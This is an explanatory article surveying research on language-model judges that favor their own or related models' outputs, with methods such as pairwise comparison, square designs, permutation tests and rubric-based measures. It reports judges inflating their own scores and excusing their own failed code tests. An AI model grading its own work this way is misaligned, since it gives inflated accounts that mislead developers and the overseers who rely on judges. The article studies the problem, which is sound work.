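# Self-preference and self-recognition in language models that judge AI outputs

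## What a language-model judge does and what counts as favoring itself

Developers now use language models such as GPT and Claude to grade text as well as write it. A model used for grading is called a *judge*. It receives one or more outputs and either scores them or chooses between them. The *generator* is the model or person that produced an output. The judge and generator are often the same model, which raises a concern about fairness. Since 2023, researchers have reported that many judges rate their own outputs above those of others, and they have argued over how much of the higher rating is deserved and what causes the rest.

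### Where developers use judges

Researchers began using language models as judges because human grading is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that includes a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. A task like that has no answer key, and older metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text do poorly on it, so they tried OpenAI's GPT-4 as the grader. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of verdicts, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. By 2026, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Pombal, Rei and Martins, described grading by language model as standard practice.

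Judges also supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and training makes answers like the high-reward ones more likely. In one training run in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen3-8B checks the answers of Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, against a list of criteria. The judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and a weighted tally of those verdicts becomes the reward. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models to reason about audio, uses a copy of the model being trained as the judge. The copy compares candidate lines of reasoning in pairs, and a candidate's reward increases with the number of other candidates it beats. This reward is added to a separate one for the final outcome.

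A model can also judge itself without training. In self-revision, which goes back to the 2023 methods Self-Refine and Reflexion, a model criticizes its own draft and then revises it. In *CriticGen* (2026), a single model scores its answer, diagnoses the weaknesses, proposes a fix and carries it out, all under the same criteria.

Safety researchers use judges to read more transcripts than any human team could. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, one model tests another in simulated situations, and a judge then scores the conversations for behavior such as deception. Human reviewers use the scores to find the most concerning transcripts, so they may never see one that the judge wrongly scores as harmless.

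There are practical reasons to let a model grade itself. On a benchmark, the strongest available model is the most credible judge, and it is usually also one of the models being tested. GPT-4, for example, was both tested on MT-Bench and used to grade the answers. For training, *AudioRSI* argues that self-grading removes the need for an outside judge and keeps the critic's standard close to what the model can do. Developers also have easy access to their own models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, described that model as "built with and mostly evaluated by Claude". Some evaluations use judges from several developers. According to the reference page *Petri*, three models from three developers scored each transcript in the Petri tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, and the final figure was the average of their scores.

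On a leaderboard, a biased judge distorts scores. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges on HealthBench, a test of medical chat. A gap of that size can reorder the top models. In training, the bias can compound because the model learns to produce outputs it already prefers, and the judge that should catch the drift has the same preferences.

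### Two ways to ask for a verdict

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge receives two outputs and picks the better one. For example, if the task is to summarize a news story about a flood, the prompt contains the story, summaries A and B, and a question about which is better. The judge might answer "B". Zheng and colleagues also let the judge declare a tie, and asked it to explain its reasoning before giving the verdict.

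In *individual scoring* the judge sees one output and gives it a score. The prompt now contains the flood story, one summary, and an instruction to rate the summary's coherence from 1 to 5, and the judge replies "4". This requires fewer judgments when there are many generators, since 16 models make 120 possible pairs, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores can miss small differences between two answers.

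A judge's written reply doesn't show how strongly it favored its answer. Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every possible next token. A judge that writes "A" may have given "A" a probability of 0.99 or 0.51, and researchers often want to know which. For a pairwise comparison, they take the probabilities of the two answer tokens and rescale them to add up to one. If "A" has 0.54 and "B" has 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the judge's confidence in A is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, did this twice for each pair, swapping the order of the texts, and averaged the results, because a text's position in the prompt tends to affect the judge's choice.

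For individual scores the usual method is a weighted average, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, wrote as

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

where the sᵢ are the scores on the scale and p(sᵢ) is the probability the judge gives each one. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) works through a case on a scale of 0 to 100: a judge that puts 60% on "30" and 40% on "40" yields a score of 34. Liu, Iter and colleagues had a practical reason for the averaging. Their judges nearly always answered in whole numbers, and often the same whole number, so that many outputs tied. GPT-4 did not reveal its token probabilities at the time, and they estimated them by asking the same question 20 times.

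Individual scores can be converted into something like a pairwise result by dividing each score by the sum of the two. In the forum summary of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, GPT-4 gives a weighted score of 2.0 to a summary by Claude 2 and 3.0 to its own summary of the same article. Claude 2's share is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, and GPT-4's is 0.6.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

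"The judge favors itself" can mean at least four things.

*Self-preference*, in the broad sense, means that a judge rates its own outputs above those of others, whether or not it has good reason to. *Unearned self-preference* is the narrower case in which the judge chooses its own output even though it is the worse of the two. *Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell text it generated from text by other models or people. Researchers test it with the same two formats, but ask "which of these did you write?" or "did you write this?" instead of asking about quality. *AI-over-human preference* means that a model chooses AI-written material over human-written material more often than human judges do. The AI-written material need not be the judge's own.

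Definitions of self-preference vary between papers. Pombal and colleagues, for instance, use "self-preference bias" only for favor that is both systematic and unjustified, and they point out that a judge may overrate its own work because it overrates every model's work.

Take a model that judges 100 pairs of news summaries, one of each pair its own, and suppose that careful readers have already settled which summary in each pair is better. If the model's own summary is better in 80 pairs and it picks exactly those 80, it shows strong self-preference and has made no mistake. Now make it a weak writer, with the better summary in only 10 pairs. It picks its own in those 10 and in 27 of the other 90. Overall it has chosen its rivals' work 63 times out of 100, so nobody would say that it prefers its own, yet 27 of its choices went to its own inferior summary. (Those 27 might be ordinary grading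 errors with nothing to do with authorship. The count alone cannot settle that.)

Recognition and preference can also occur separately. A model might identify its own summary in every pair, yet always agree with careful readers about which summary is better. Another might identify authorship no better than chance but choose its own summaries most of the time, because it writes tersely and scores terse writing highly, whoever wrote it.

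A commenter on the forum summary described another way a judge could favor its own answers, without needing to recognize them. To grade an answer, a judge in effect has to answer the question itself and compare. Two runs of the same model tend to agree, so the judge is more likely to mark its own answer correct, much as a person would when grading an exam they had forgotten taking.

Finally, the model would show AI-over-human preference if it picked any machine's summary over a journalist's, even where the readers preferred the journalist's, but did not favor its own summaries over other machines'. If all 100 rival summaries came from journalists, its choices would look the same as those of a model that favors only itself, so these experiments need rivals from other machines to distinguish the two.

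A judge shows *family preference* when it favors outputs of other models from the same developer or lineage. This falls between favoring its own outputs and favoring AI text in general. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the Arena-Hard benchmark with GPT-4-Turbo as its default judge, reported a mild case in which GPT models ranked slightly higher on average than people had placed them, and Anthropic's Claude models lower. Pombal and colleagues count Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, two sizes of one Google model, as related, but note that many models from different companies are probably related to some degree too, since developers train on similar data or on one another's outputs.

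"Self" here means only "the same model". When GPT-4 grades a summary by GPT-4, the writing and the grading are separate runs with different prompts, and the second run receives only the text from the first unless someone adds a label. Panickssery and colleagues, who tested whether recognition drives preference, say explicitly that they use "self" in this empirical sense and do not claim that a model has any notion of itself. "Prefer" likewise describes only a pattern in the model's choices.

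### The first reports

The early evidence dates from 2023, and it did not agree on which models showed the effect.

Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and looked for it by comparing six models' win rates under different model judges and under human graders. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. But the judges also favored some other models, and the data were limited, so the team concluded that they could not tell whether the bias was real. A controlled test would have required rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do that. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) later examined the published votes and found that GPT-4 slightly favored its own answers.

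Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. Sixteen models answered 50 questions and then judged the answers in pairs, with each model identified by an alias such as "System Star". A judge choosing at random would have scored 0.24 on their measure of "egocentric bias". GPT-4 scored 0.78, ChatGPT 0.58 and the small open model Koala 0.48, while InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, was near chance at 0.28 and Llama 2 was well below it at 0.06. When real model names replaced the aliases, GPT-4 fell to 0.06 and ChatGPT to 0.17, while Koala rose to 0.86.

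*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) found self-preference in every evaluator it tested, across six model families including BART, T5, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each evaluator scored a summary by the probability it assigned to each word, given the source article or a reference summary, rather than by stating a judgment. A model tends to generate text to which it assigns high probability, so a high score for its own text is almost built into this method. The effect was stronger when the evaluator had no human reference summary, and stronger still when the generator and evaluator matched in size and fine-tuning.

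Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline each team used. Zheng and colleagues compared a judge's ratings with people's, so a model that rates its own answers highly shows no bias if people rate them just as highly. Koo and colleagues compared the judge with chance, so GPT-4's 0.78 must include some wins it deserved. They acknowledged this problem and replied that all the models' answers were about equally similar to the reference answers, but that similarity is a crude measure of quality on open-ended questions. The difference in baselines may be enough to explain why GPT-3.5 appears unbiased in Zheng and colleagues' study while ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, appears to favor itself in Koo and colleagues'.

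In the same year, Liu, Iter and colleagues found an early sign that a language-model judge may prefer AI text to human text. They had GPT-4 score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. On average, it scored the GPT-3.5 summaries higher, even among the articles for which human judges had preferred the freelancer's summary. The human judges agreed with one another very little, which weakens the result. Since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both come from OpenAI, a preference for models from the same family would explain the result just as well.

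None of the 2023 studies fully separated favoritism from bad judging. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) checked examples from previous work by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples remained statistically significant.

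## Setting up the measurement: pairs, scores and rubrics

A judge's verdict depends on the output's quality, its position in the prompt and how leniently the judge scores in general, as well as on any favoritism. The 2023 studies controlled for at most some of the first three factors. Later researchers designed studies that hold these factors constant or estimate them separately.

### Collecting the verdicts

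The first step is to choose a task on which outputs differ in quality for reasons a competent reader could point to. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, avoided requests such as "Tell me a joke", where a verdict is mostly taste. Tasks with an answer key or a code test also provide a reference verdict, a judgment of which output is better that does not come from the judge.

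Several generators answer the same prompts, because with a single rival, a judge that seems to favor its own output may only dislike that rival's style. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected answers from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) to 200 prompts from three chat benchmarks. They dropped six prompts on which at least one answer failed a basic check of length and quality. They also excluded a fifth family, Falcon, whose judge declared a tie 88.5% of the time, compared with an average of 3.4% for the others. They fixed both rules before computing any preference, so they could not have chosen the exclusions to suit the result.

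The prompt should hide who wrote each output, usually by labeling the outputs A and B. Names alone can change the verdict, as they did for GPT-4 in the experiment by Koo and colleagues.

Each judge sees each pair twice, once in each order. Awuni and colleagues had 194 usable prompts, six pairings of the four families, two orders and four judges, which makes 9,312 judgments. An output earns 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its score for the pair is the average over the two orders.

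### What position bias does to the result

Each pair is judged in both orders because judges often choose by position. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. This reversal rate ranged from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma.

Some reversals come from randomness in the judge's choices. Suppose a judge picks one particular answer with probability p, whatever the order. It picks different answers in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5, so a higher reversal rate means that the judge is following position. If the judge instead ignores content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability q, it reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's 78.8% reversal rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88. Reversal rates under 50%, like those of Qwen and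 Llama, could come from either randomness or position bias.

Averaging the results from both orders stops position from favoring either output, but it pulls the result toward 50%. Suppose a judge compares one of its own outputs with another output in each of 100 pairs. It decides 60 pairs on content and picks its own output in 45 of them. In the other 40, it picks whichever output comes first, so each pair counts as half a win. The judge's own outputs therefore win (45 + 20) / 100 = 65% of the time. Dropping the 40 pairs where the verdict changed with the order would give 45 / 60 = 75%. Averaging shrinks the margin over 50% by the fraction of pairs decided by position, which here is 40%, so the margin falls from 25 points to 15.

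Averaging keeps every pair and measures how much the judge's preference changes the overall result. Dropping the flipped pairs measures how strong the preference is where the judge's verdict is stable, but the judge's own behavior then determines which pairs count. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favored their own family by an average of 6.7 percentage points with averaging and 21.1 with dropping. Counting flipped pairs as ties would alone have reduced 21.1 only to about 9, since 44.6% of pairs were consistent. The rest of the gap probably comes from a change in the mix of models, because Qwen contributed many more consistent pairs than Gemma. Awuni and colleagues used the smaller figure as their estimate and reported the larger one only as a sensitivity check, which seems right.

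Position bias can also imitate or hide self-preference when it is stronger in some comparisons than in others. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found both effects in data from an experiment in which models chose between AI-written and human-written descriptions. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, position decided 72% of the items, against 26% in the comparison cells. Its own descriptions therefore appeared to do 19.5 points worse than the comparison, but they did 1.9 points better among items where the verdict was the same in both orders. Mixtral's apparent advantage of 12.1 points shrank to 0.2. Swapping the order is therefore not quite enough, and a careful study also reports how often the verdict flipped for each combination of judge and generator.

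### The square design

Comparing how often a judge picks its own output with how often it picks other models' outputs is misleading, because a model that writes well deserves to win. By this measure, Qwen favored its own family by 16.0 points in the data of Awuni and colleagues, and Yi by −0.4, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. When they kept the answers fixed and compared judges instead, both families had the same advantage of 7.6 points. Qwen's answers earned 62.0% from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other three, while Yi's earned 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others.

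To make this comparison for every model, researchers use a square design, in which the same k models generate and judge the outputs. The results fill a k × k table. In the version below, which uses invented numbers, each cell is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred a generator's output to a fixed alternative, such as a baseline answer to the same prompt.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
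|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | **0.70** | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Generator B | 0.60 | **0.62** | 0.56 |
| Generator C | 0.58 | 0.56 | **0.58** |

The diagonal, in bold, holds each model's verdicts on its own work. Żatuchin describes such a table with the model

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

where yᵢⱼ is the share that judge j gives generator i, and μ is the overall mean. The generator effect aᵢ is high if every judge likes generator i's outputs, and the judge effect bⱼ is high if judge j is generous to every generator. The bracket equals 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so γ is the extra share a model gives to its own outputs, the *own-model premium*. The last term, eᵢⱼ, is noise.

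The average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the other cells estimates the premium, γ. Every generator and every judge appears once on the diagonal and k − 1 times off it, so both averages contain μ, the average generator effect and the average judge effect. Only the diagonal average also contains γ, so the difference is γ plus noise. In the example, the diagonal average is (0.70 + 0.62 + 0.58) / 3 = 0.633, the other six cells average 0.60, and the estimated premium is about 0.033.

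Judge B in this table gives A's outputs a higher share than its own, 0.66 against 0.62, because generator A produces the best outputs. Judge B still contributes to a positive premium because it rates its own outputs more highly than the other two judges do. The method needs a complete table. If a cell is missing, the generators no longer appear equally often in both averages, and the researcher has to fit the full model.

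### Could the premium be chance?

A premium of 0.033 might come from noise in the nine cells. The usual check is an exact permutation test. If authorship makes no difference, it should not matter which judge counts as a generator's "own", so the researcher reassigns the "own" labels in every possible way, without moving the numbers, and recomputes the premium each time. For instance, one relabeling treats judge B as A's own judge and judge A as B's, and keeps judge C as C's own. The "diagonal" is then 0.66, 0.60 and 0.58, and the premium is 0.003.

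Three models allow 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 relabelings, including the true labeling. In the example, their premiums are 0.033, 0.003, 0.003, −0.007, −0.017 and −0.017. The p-value is the fraction of relabelings whose premium is at least as large as that of the true labeling. The true labeling has the largest premium, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17.

With three models, the smallest possible p is 0.167, however strong the favoritism, because the true labeling always counts as one of the six. Four models allow 24 relabelings and a smallest p of 0.042, and five allow 120 and a smallest p of 0.008. An experiment therefore needs at least four models to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05 with this test. Żatuchin's remark that three models are enough to detect a premium of 0.10 can hold only for a calculation from standard errors.

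Beyond that minimum, extra models still help more than extra trials. Żatuchin gives the standard error of the premium as

√[(σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1)]

where p is now the typical share in a cell, n the number of trials per cell, and σ the part of the noise that belongs to a particular combination of judge and generator. A judge might dislike one rival's formatting, for example, and asking it about another thousand outputs in the same format won't average that away. More trials shrink only the second term, while more models shrink the whole expression.

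If σ is 0.037, as Żatuchin estimated, a design with five models and 200 trials per cell has a 66% chance of detecting a true premium of 0.05. Raising the number of trials to 3,000 per cell increases that chance to 85%. Using eight models with 200 trials per cell increases it to 86% and requires 12,800 trials in total instead of 75,000.

Ignoring this kind of noise makes weak results look strong. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, a regression on the individual trials that didn't account for it put the own-model premium 3.9 standard errors above zero, while the permutation test on the same tables gave p = 0.14.

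### Estimating the bias of each judge separately

The premium is one number for a whole group of models, so a judge that favors itself and a judge that is hard on itself can cancel out. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used a regression that estimates the bias judge by judge. It requires an independent score for every output, and for this they hired trained human raters. Leaving out constants for the different grading criteria, the equation is

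judge's score = δ + β × human score + γ (if the output is the judge's own) + λ (if a relative wrote it)

Here δ is the judge's leniency and β is how closely its scores follow the human ones. In their example, δ is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. An output that people score at 0.5 then receives 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did. Including the human score keeps differences in quality out of γ. Without it, a judge could inflate its own poor outputs and still look fair, because their scores would only catch up with those of better outputs from other models.

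The data covered 596 question-answering and summarization prompts, with answers from nine models. Three people rated each answer on up to six criteria such as completeness and conciseness, and the same nine models served as judges. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than those of other models, mainly when it judged whether an answer stayed faithful to its source. The effects were small, around 0.02 when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, but the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about that much.

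The estimates depend on the accuracy of the human scores. If GPT-4o's answers are better in ways the raters missed, the extra credit it gives them raises γ and looks like bias. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was modest (0.28, where 1 is perfect). Spiliopoulou and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they replaced the human scores with scores from language models of other families, and when they separately controlled for answer length.

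### Grading by yes-or-no criteria

Many newer benchmarks give the judge a *rubric* instead of asking it to compare pairs or assign overall scores. A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "the response contains no commas", and the judge marks each one as met or not met. Pombal and colleagues tested whether this format limits favoritism, using 12 models that served as both generators and judges.

One rubric-based measure of self-preference uses the rate at which a judge wrongly marks failed criteria as met. It divides the rate for the judge's own outputs by the average rate for outputs of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient toward both, and a ratio of 1.5 means it makes this error 50% more often for its own outputs.

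Two of the benchmarks had criteria that a program can check. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but this is based on only 7 wrong passes among 32 failed criteria. On LiveCodeBench, where the judge decides whether a program passes each test in a set, eight judges had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. It wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed (128 of 337), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models.

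A ratio this large partly reflects a small denominator. GPT-5 was an accurate judge, right on 97% of all the tests, so a modest number of excused failures would produce a high ratio. A lenient judge has a large denominator, which keeps its ratio low. Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of other models' failures on IFEval, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.05 even if it had excused every failure of its own. The underlying rates are more informative than the ratios alone.

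GPT-5's mistakes might also be subtler than those of weaker models, and so harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to excuse its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12 times as likely to excuse its own as Qwen 3 235B's. Subtler mistakes are therefore probably not the whole explanation, but this result does not show that GPT-5 prefers its own style. A model that misunderstood a programming problem when writing the code may well misunderstand it again when grading.

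The medical benchmark, HealthBench, has 48,562 criteria, many of them matters of opinion such as tone. No program can check these, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges from different families. The ratios ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, which was harder on itself, to 1.54 for GPT-5. Six judges had ratios significantly above 1, and four had ratios significantly below 1. After subtracting each judge's general leniency, Pombal and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B added nearly 11 points out of 100 to its own total score, while GPT-5 added roughly 4. These figures are probably somewhat low for the GPT models, because the reference panel included a model from the same family. When they removed that model, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and that of GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model, rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

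Authorship raised the odds of an overly favorable verdict roughly twice as much on criteria about emergency referrals as on criteria with no assigned theme. The estimated effect was even larger for criteria about communication, but very uncertain.

On IFEval, the open models showed significantly more self-preference when they chose between two answers than when they checked rubric criteria one by one. Giving a single overall score reduced self-preference about as much as using a rubric. One possible reason pairwise comparison did worse is that the judge sees its own answer next to another model's, which may make its own easier to recognize.

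### Family preference without self-judgments

A judge's relatives complicate the square design. If a model also favors its siblings, their cells raise the off-diagonal average and make the own-model premium look smaller than it is. Żatuchin found this in a table from Tan and colleagues (2024), in which two GPT and two Llama models chose between a retrieved passage and one that a model had written. The own-model premium was 0.148 at first, and 0.203 once the equation included a separate term for family. The family term itself was 0.163. (A passage a model has written also tends to repeat what that model already believes, so this table measures more than taste in writing.)

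The clearest way to measure family preference is to exclude self-judgments. Awuni and colleagues did this by comparing the grades a model's answers received from another model in its family with the grades they received from judges in the other three families. Judges from all four families favored their own, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for both Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Differences in quality don't seem to explain this. On 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed on a verdict, adding that verdict to the statistical model barely changed the effect. The size of the preference is less certain than its direction. Across 72 reasonable ways of running the analysis, the average ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and removing the Qwen judge cut the main estimate from 6.7 points to 3.7.

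*Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used individual verdicts instead of pairs. Five models answered 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from German medical exam preparation, and nine models marked each answer correct or incorrect. For each answer, the study compared a judge's mark with the average mark from judges outside that judge's family. GPT-5.4 Mini was 6.6 points more favorable to GPT-5 Nano's answers than the outside judges were, and Gemma 3 4B was 11.5 points more favorable to those of Gemma 3 27B. Judges favored another model from the same family in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.2 points lower than the outside judges did.

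Because every judge marked the same answers, these gaps cannot come from differences in quality, but they can come from differences in leniency. Unlike the square design, the method of Philipp and colleagues does not subtract a judge's general leniency, so a judge that marks most answers correct would appear to favor all models, including its relatives. Gemma 3 4B agreed with the physicians least of all nine judges and was 16.3 points too favorable to its own answers, so some of its 11.5 points may reflect general leniency. The estimates from Awuni and colleagues do not have this weakness, because a judge cannot favor both answers in a pairwise comparison.

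## Checking whether the judge's own answer was better or the judge merely unsure

A judge may pick its own answer without favoritism, either because that answer is better or because the judge cannot tell which is better and picks its own by chance. To account for quality, a researcher needs to know which answer in each pair was better. Accounting for chance also requires knowing how often the same judge picks other models' bad answers.

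### Splitting the bias into two parts

The reference verdict on a pair can come from an answer key, code tests, human raters or a panel of models unrelated to the judge. Once every pair has a verdict, three rates describe the judge's behavior. *Accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. *Earned self-preference* is how often the judge picks its own answer in those pairs. *Unearned self-preference* is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse.

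Roytburg and colleagues define a judge's bias as the share of pairs in which it picks itself minus the share it deserves to win. The judge picks itself in accuracy × earned + (1 − accuracy) × unearned of all pairs, and it deserves to win a share equal to its accuracy. Subtracting and rearranging gives

bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned self-preference − accuracy × (1 − earned self-preference)

The formula is the credit a judge gives to its losing answers minus the credit it withholds from its winning answers.

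Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 80% of pairs. The judge picks its own answer in 95% of those pairs and in 60% of the pairs where its answer is worse. It therefore picks its own answer in 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88 of all pairs. Its answer is better in only 0.80 of them, so the bias is 8 percentage points. This equals the 12% of pairs in which it wrongly picks its own answer minus the 4% in which it wrongly picks the other answer.

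The 8 points measure how much the judge distorts a leaderboard's results. The 60% is more alarming for someone who relies on the judge to catch its own mistakes, because the judge misses its own inferior answers more often than it catches them.

Ordinary grading errors also change the measured bias. Suppose a judge gets 10% of pairs wrong, regardless of who wrote the answers. If its own answer is better in 80% of pairs, the formula gives 0.20 × 0.10 − 0.80 × 0.10, or −6 points, and the judge appears biased against its own answers. If its own answer is better in only 20% of pairs, the same error rate gives +6 points, and the judge appears to favor itself.

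### Questions with an answer key

Questions with a correct answer give the cleanest reference verdicts. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 math problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and a set of programming tasks with code tests. The judges were 11 open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B (1 billion parameters) to GPT-4o. This makes the judges comparable, since none had easier opponents than another. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders.

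Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.80 on math, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 on code. Stronger models also picked their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. In math pairs with exactly one correct answer, when Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B picked their own answer, it was correct about 97% of the time. On factual questions and code, it was correct between 81% and 89% of the time. When Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest of the Llama judges, picked its own answer, it was correct 52% of the time on math and 33% on factual questions.

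The strong models did much worse on the questions they had answered incorrectly. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its rival was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on math and 73% on factual questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rates were 58% and 54%. A strong model can have a high rate of unearned self-preference even if nearly all its votes for itself are correct, because it rarely has the worse answer. If it has the better answer in 95 of 100 pairs, and picks itself in all of those and in four of the other five, then 96% of its votes for itself are correct but its rate of unearned self-preference is 80%.

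Chen, Wei and colleagues concluded that stronger models show more unearned self-preference when they err. Their tables support this well for factual questions, where the rate rose from 30% for Llama 3.2 3B to 73% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 54% to about 75% between the smallest and largest Qwen judges. But on math, the Llama judges' rates stayed between 29% and 40% at every size. The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B is also weak evidence. It is an unweighted average of the rates against seven rivals, five of which are 100%. Those five probably come from a handful of problems each, because a model this strong seldom gets a problem wrong that a weak rival gets right. Against GPT-4o and Mistral Small, the rates were 53% and 50%.

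A judge can show a high rate of unearned self-preference without favoring answers because it wrote them. If it solves the problem again while grading, it may repeat its mistake. If it always does, its bias will equal its error rate, but it would also choose another model's answer that contained the same mistake. A judge with no idea of the solution will pick its own answer about half the time. Strong models may tend to repeat their mistakes and weak ones to guess, which would produce the trend on factual questions without favoritism.

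### A panel of neutral models

Open-ended tasks such as giving advice have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the reference verdict from a panel of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The main set of judges excluded these three model families so that no panel member graded its own answers or those of a closely related model. The judges were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models. The tasks were general instructions from AlpacaEval, German-to-English translation, and questions that test truthfulness, with 500 examples of each.

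Their measure, the DBG score, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them. This is the bias from the formula above, with accuracy taken from the panel's verdicts. In one comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%. The Llama judge gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, which suggests that at least one of the two judges was favoring itself. The panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen underrated its own work by about 2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5.

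The bias was much smaller in larger models. When Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes compared their own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, the bias score was 41.7 points for the 0.5B model and 2.1 for the 14B model. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore recommended larger judges. This appears to contradict the finding of Chen, Wei and colleagues that stronger models show more unearned self-preference.

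The two teams measured different things. The DBG score covers all pairs, including those where the judge's own answer deserves to win, and guessing can strongly affect it. A judge that chooses at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If the panel gives those answers a win rate of 8%, the score will be 42 points, almost exactly what the 0.5B model received. A model that small writes poor answers and can hardly tell them from good ones, so its score may not reflect any favoritism.

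The panel also makes mistakes. Chen, Wang and colleagues asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. People preferred the larger model's answer in 63 pairs and the panel preferred it in 66, but the panel and people agreed on only 74 pairs. Always choosing the larger model would have matched people's choices on 63. Corrected for chance, the panel's agreement with people is about 0.43, where 1 is perfect. The panel may therefore estimate a win rate well but still be wrong about many individual pairs. If it wrongly marks a judge's own answer as worse, the judge will seem to show unearned self-preference when it correctly picks that answer.

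### Putting another model's wrong answer in its place

To find out how much unearned self-preference comes from bad judging, Roytburg and colleagues measured how often a judge falls for inferior answers it did not write. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find the questions on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's, according to the reference verdict.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability it gives to a vote for its own.
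3. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that rival's. Put each of these in the place of the judge's answer, ask again, and average the probabilities.
4. Subtract the probability in step 3 from the one in step 2.

The result is the judge's *excess* preference for its own losing answers. In step 3 the judge sees the same question and the same rival, but neither answer is its own, so a vote for the losing answer can only be a judging error. If the judge votes for the losing answer as often in step 3 as in step 2, authorship explains none of its behavior in step 2. A paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, tests whether the excess is greater than zero.

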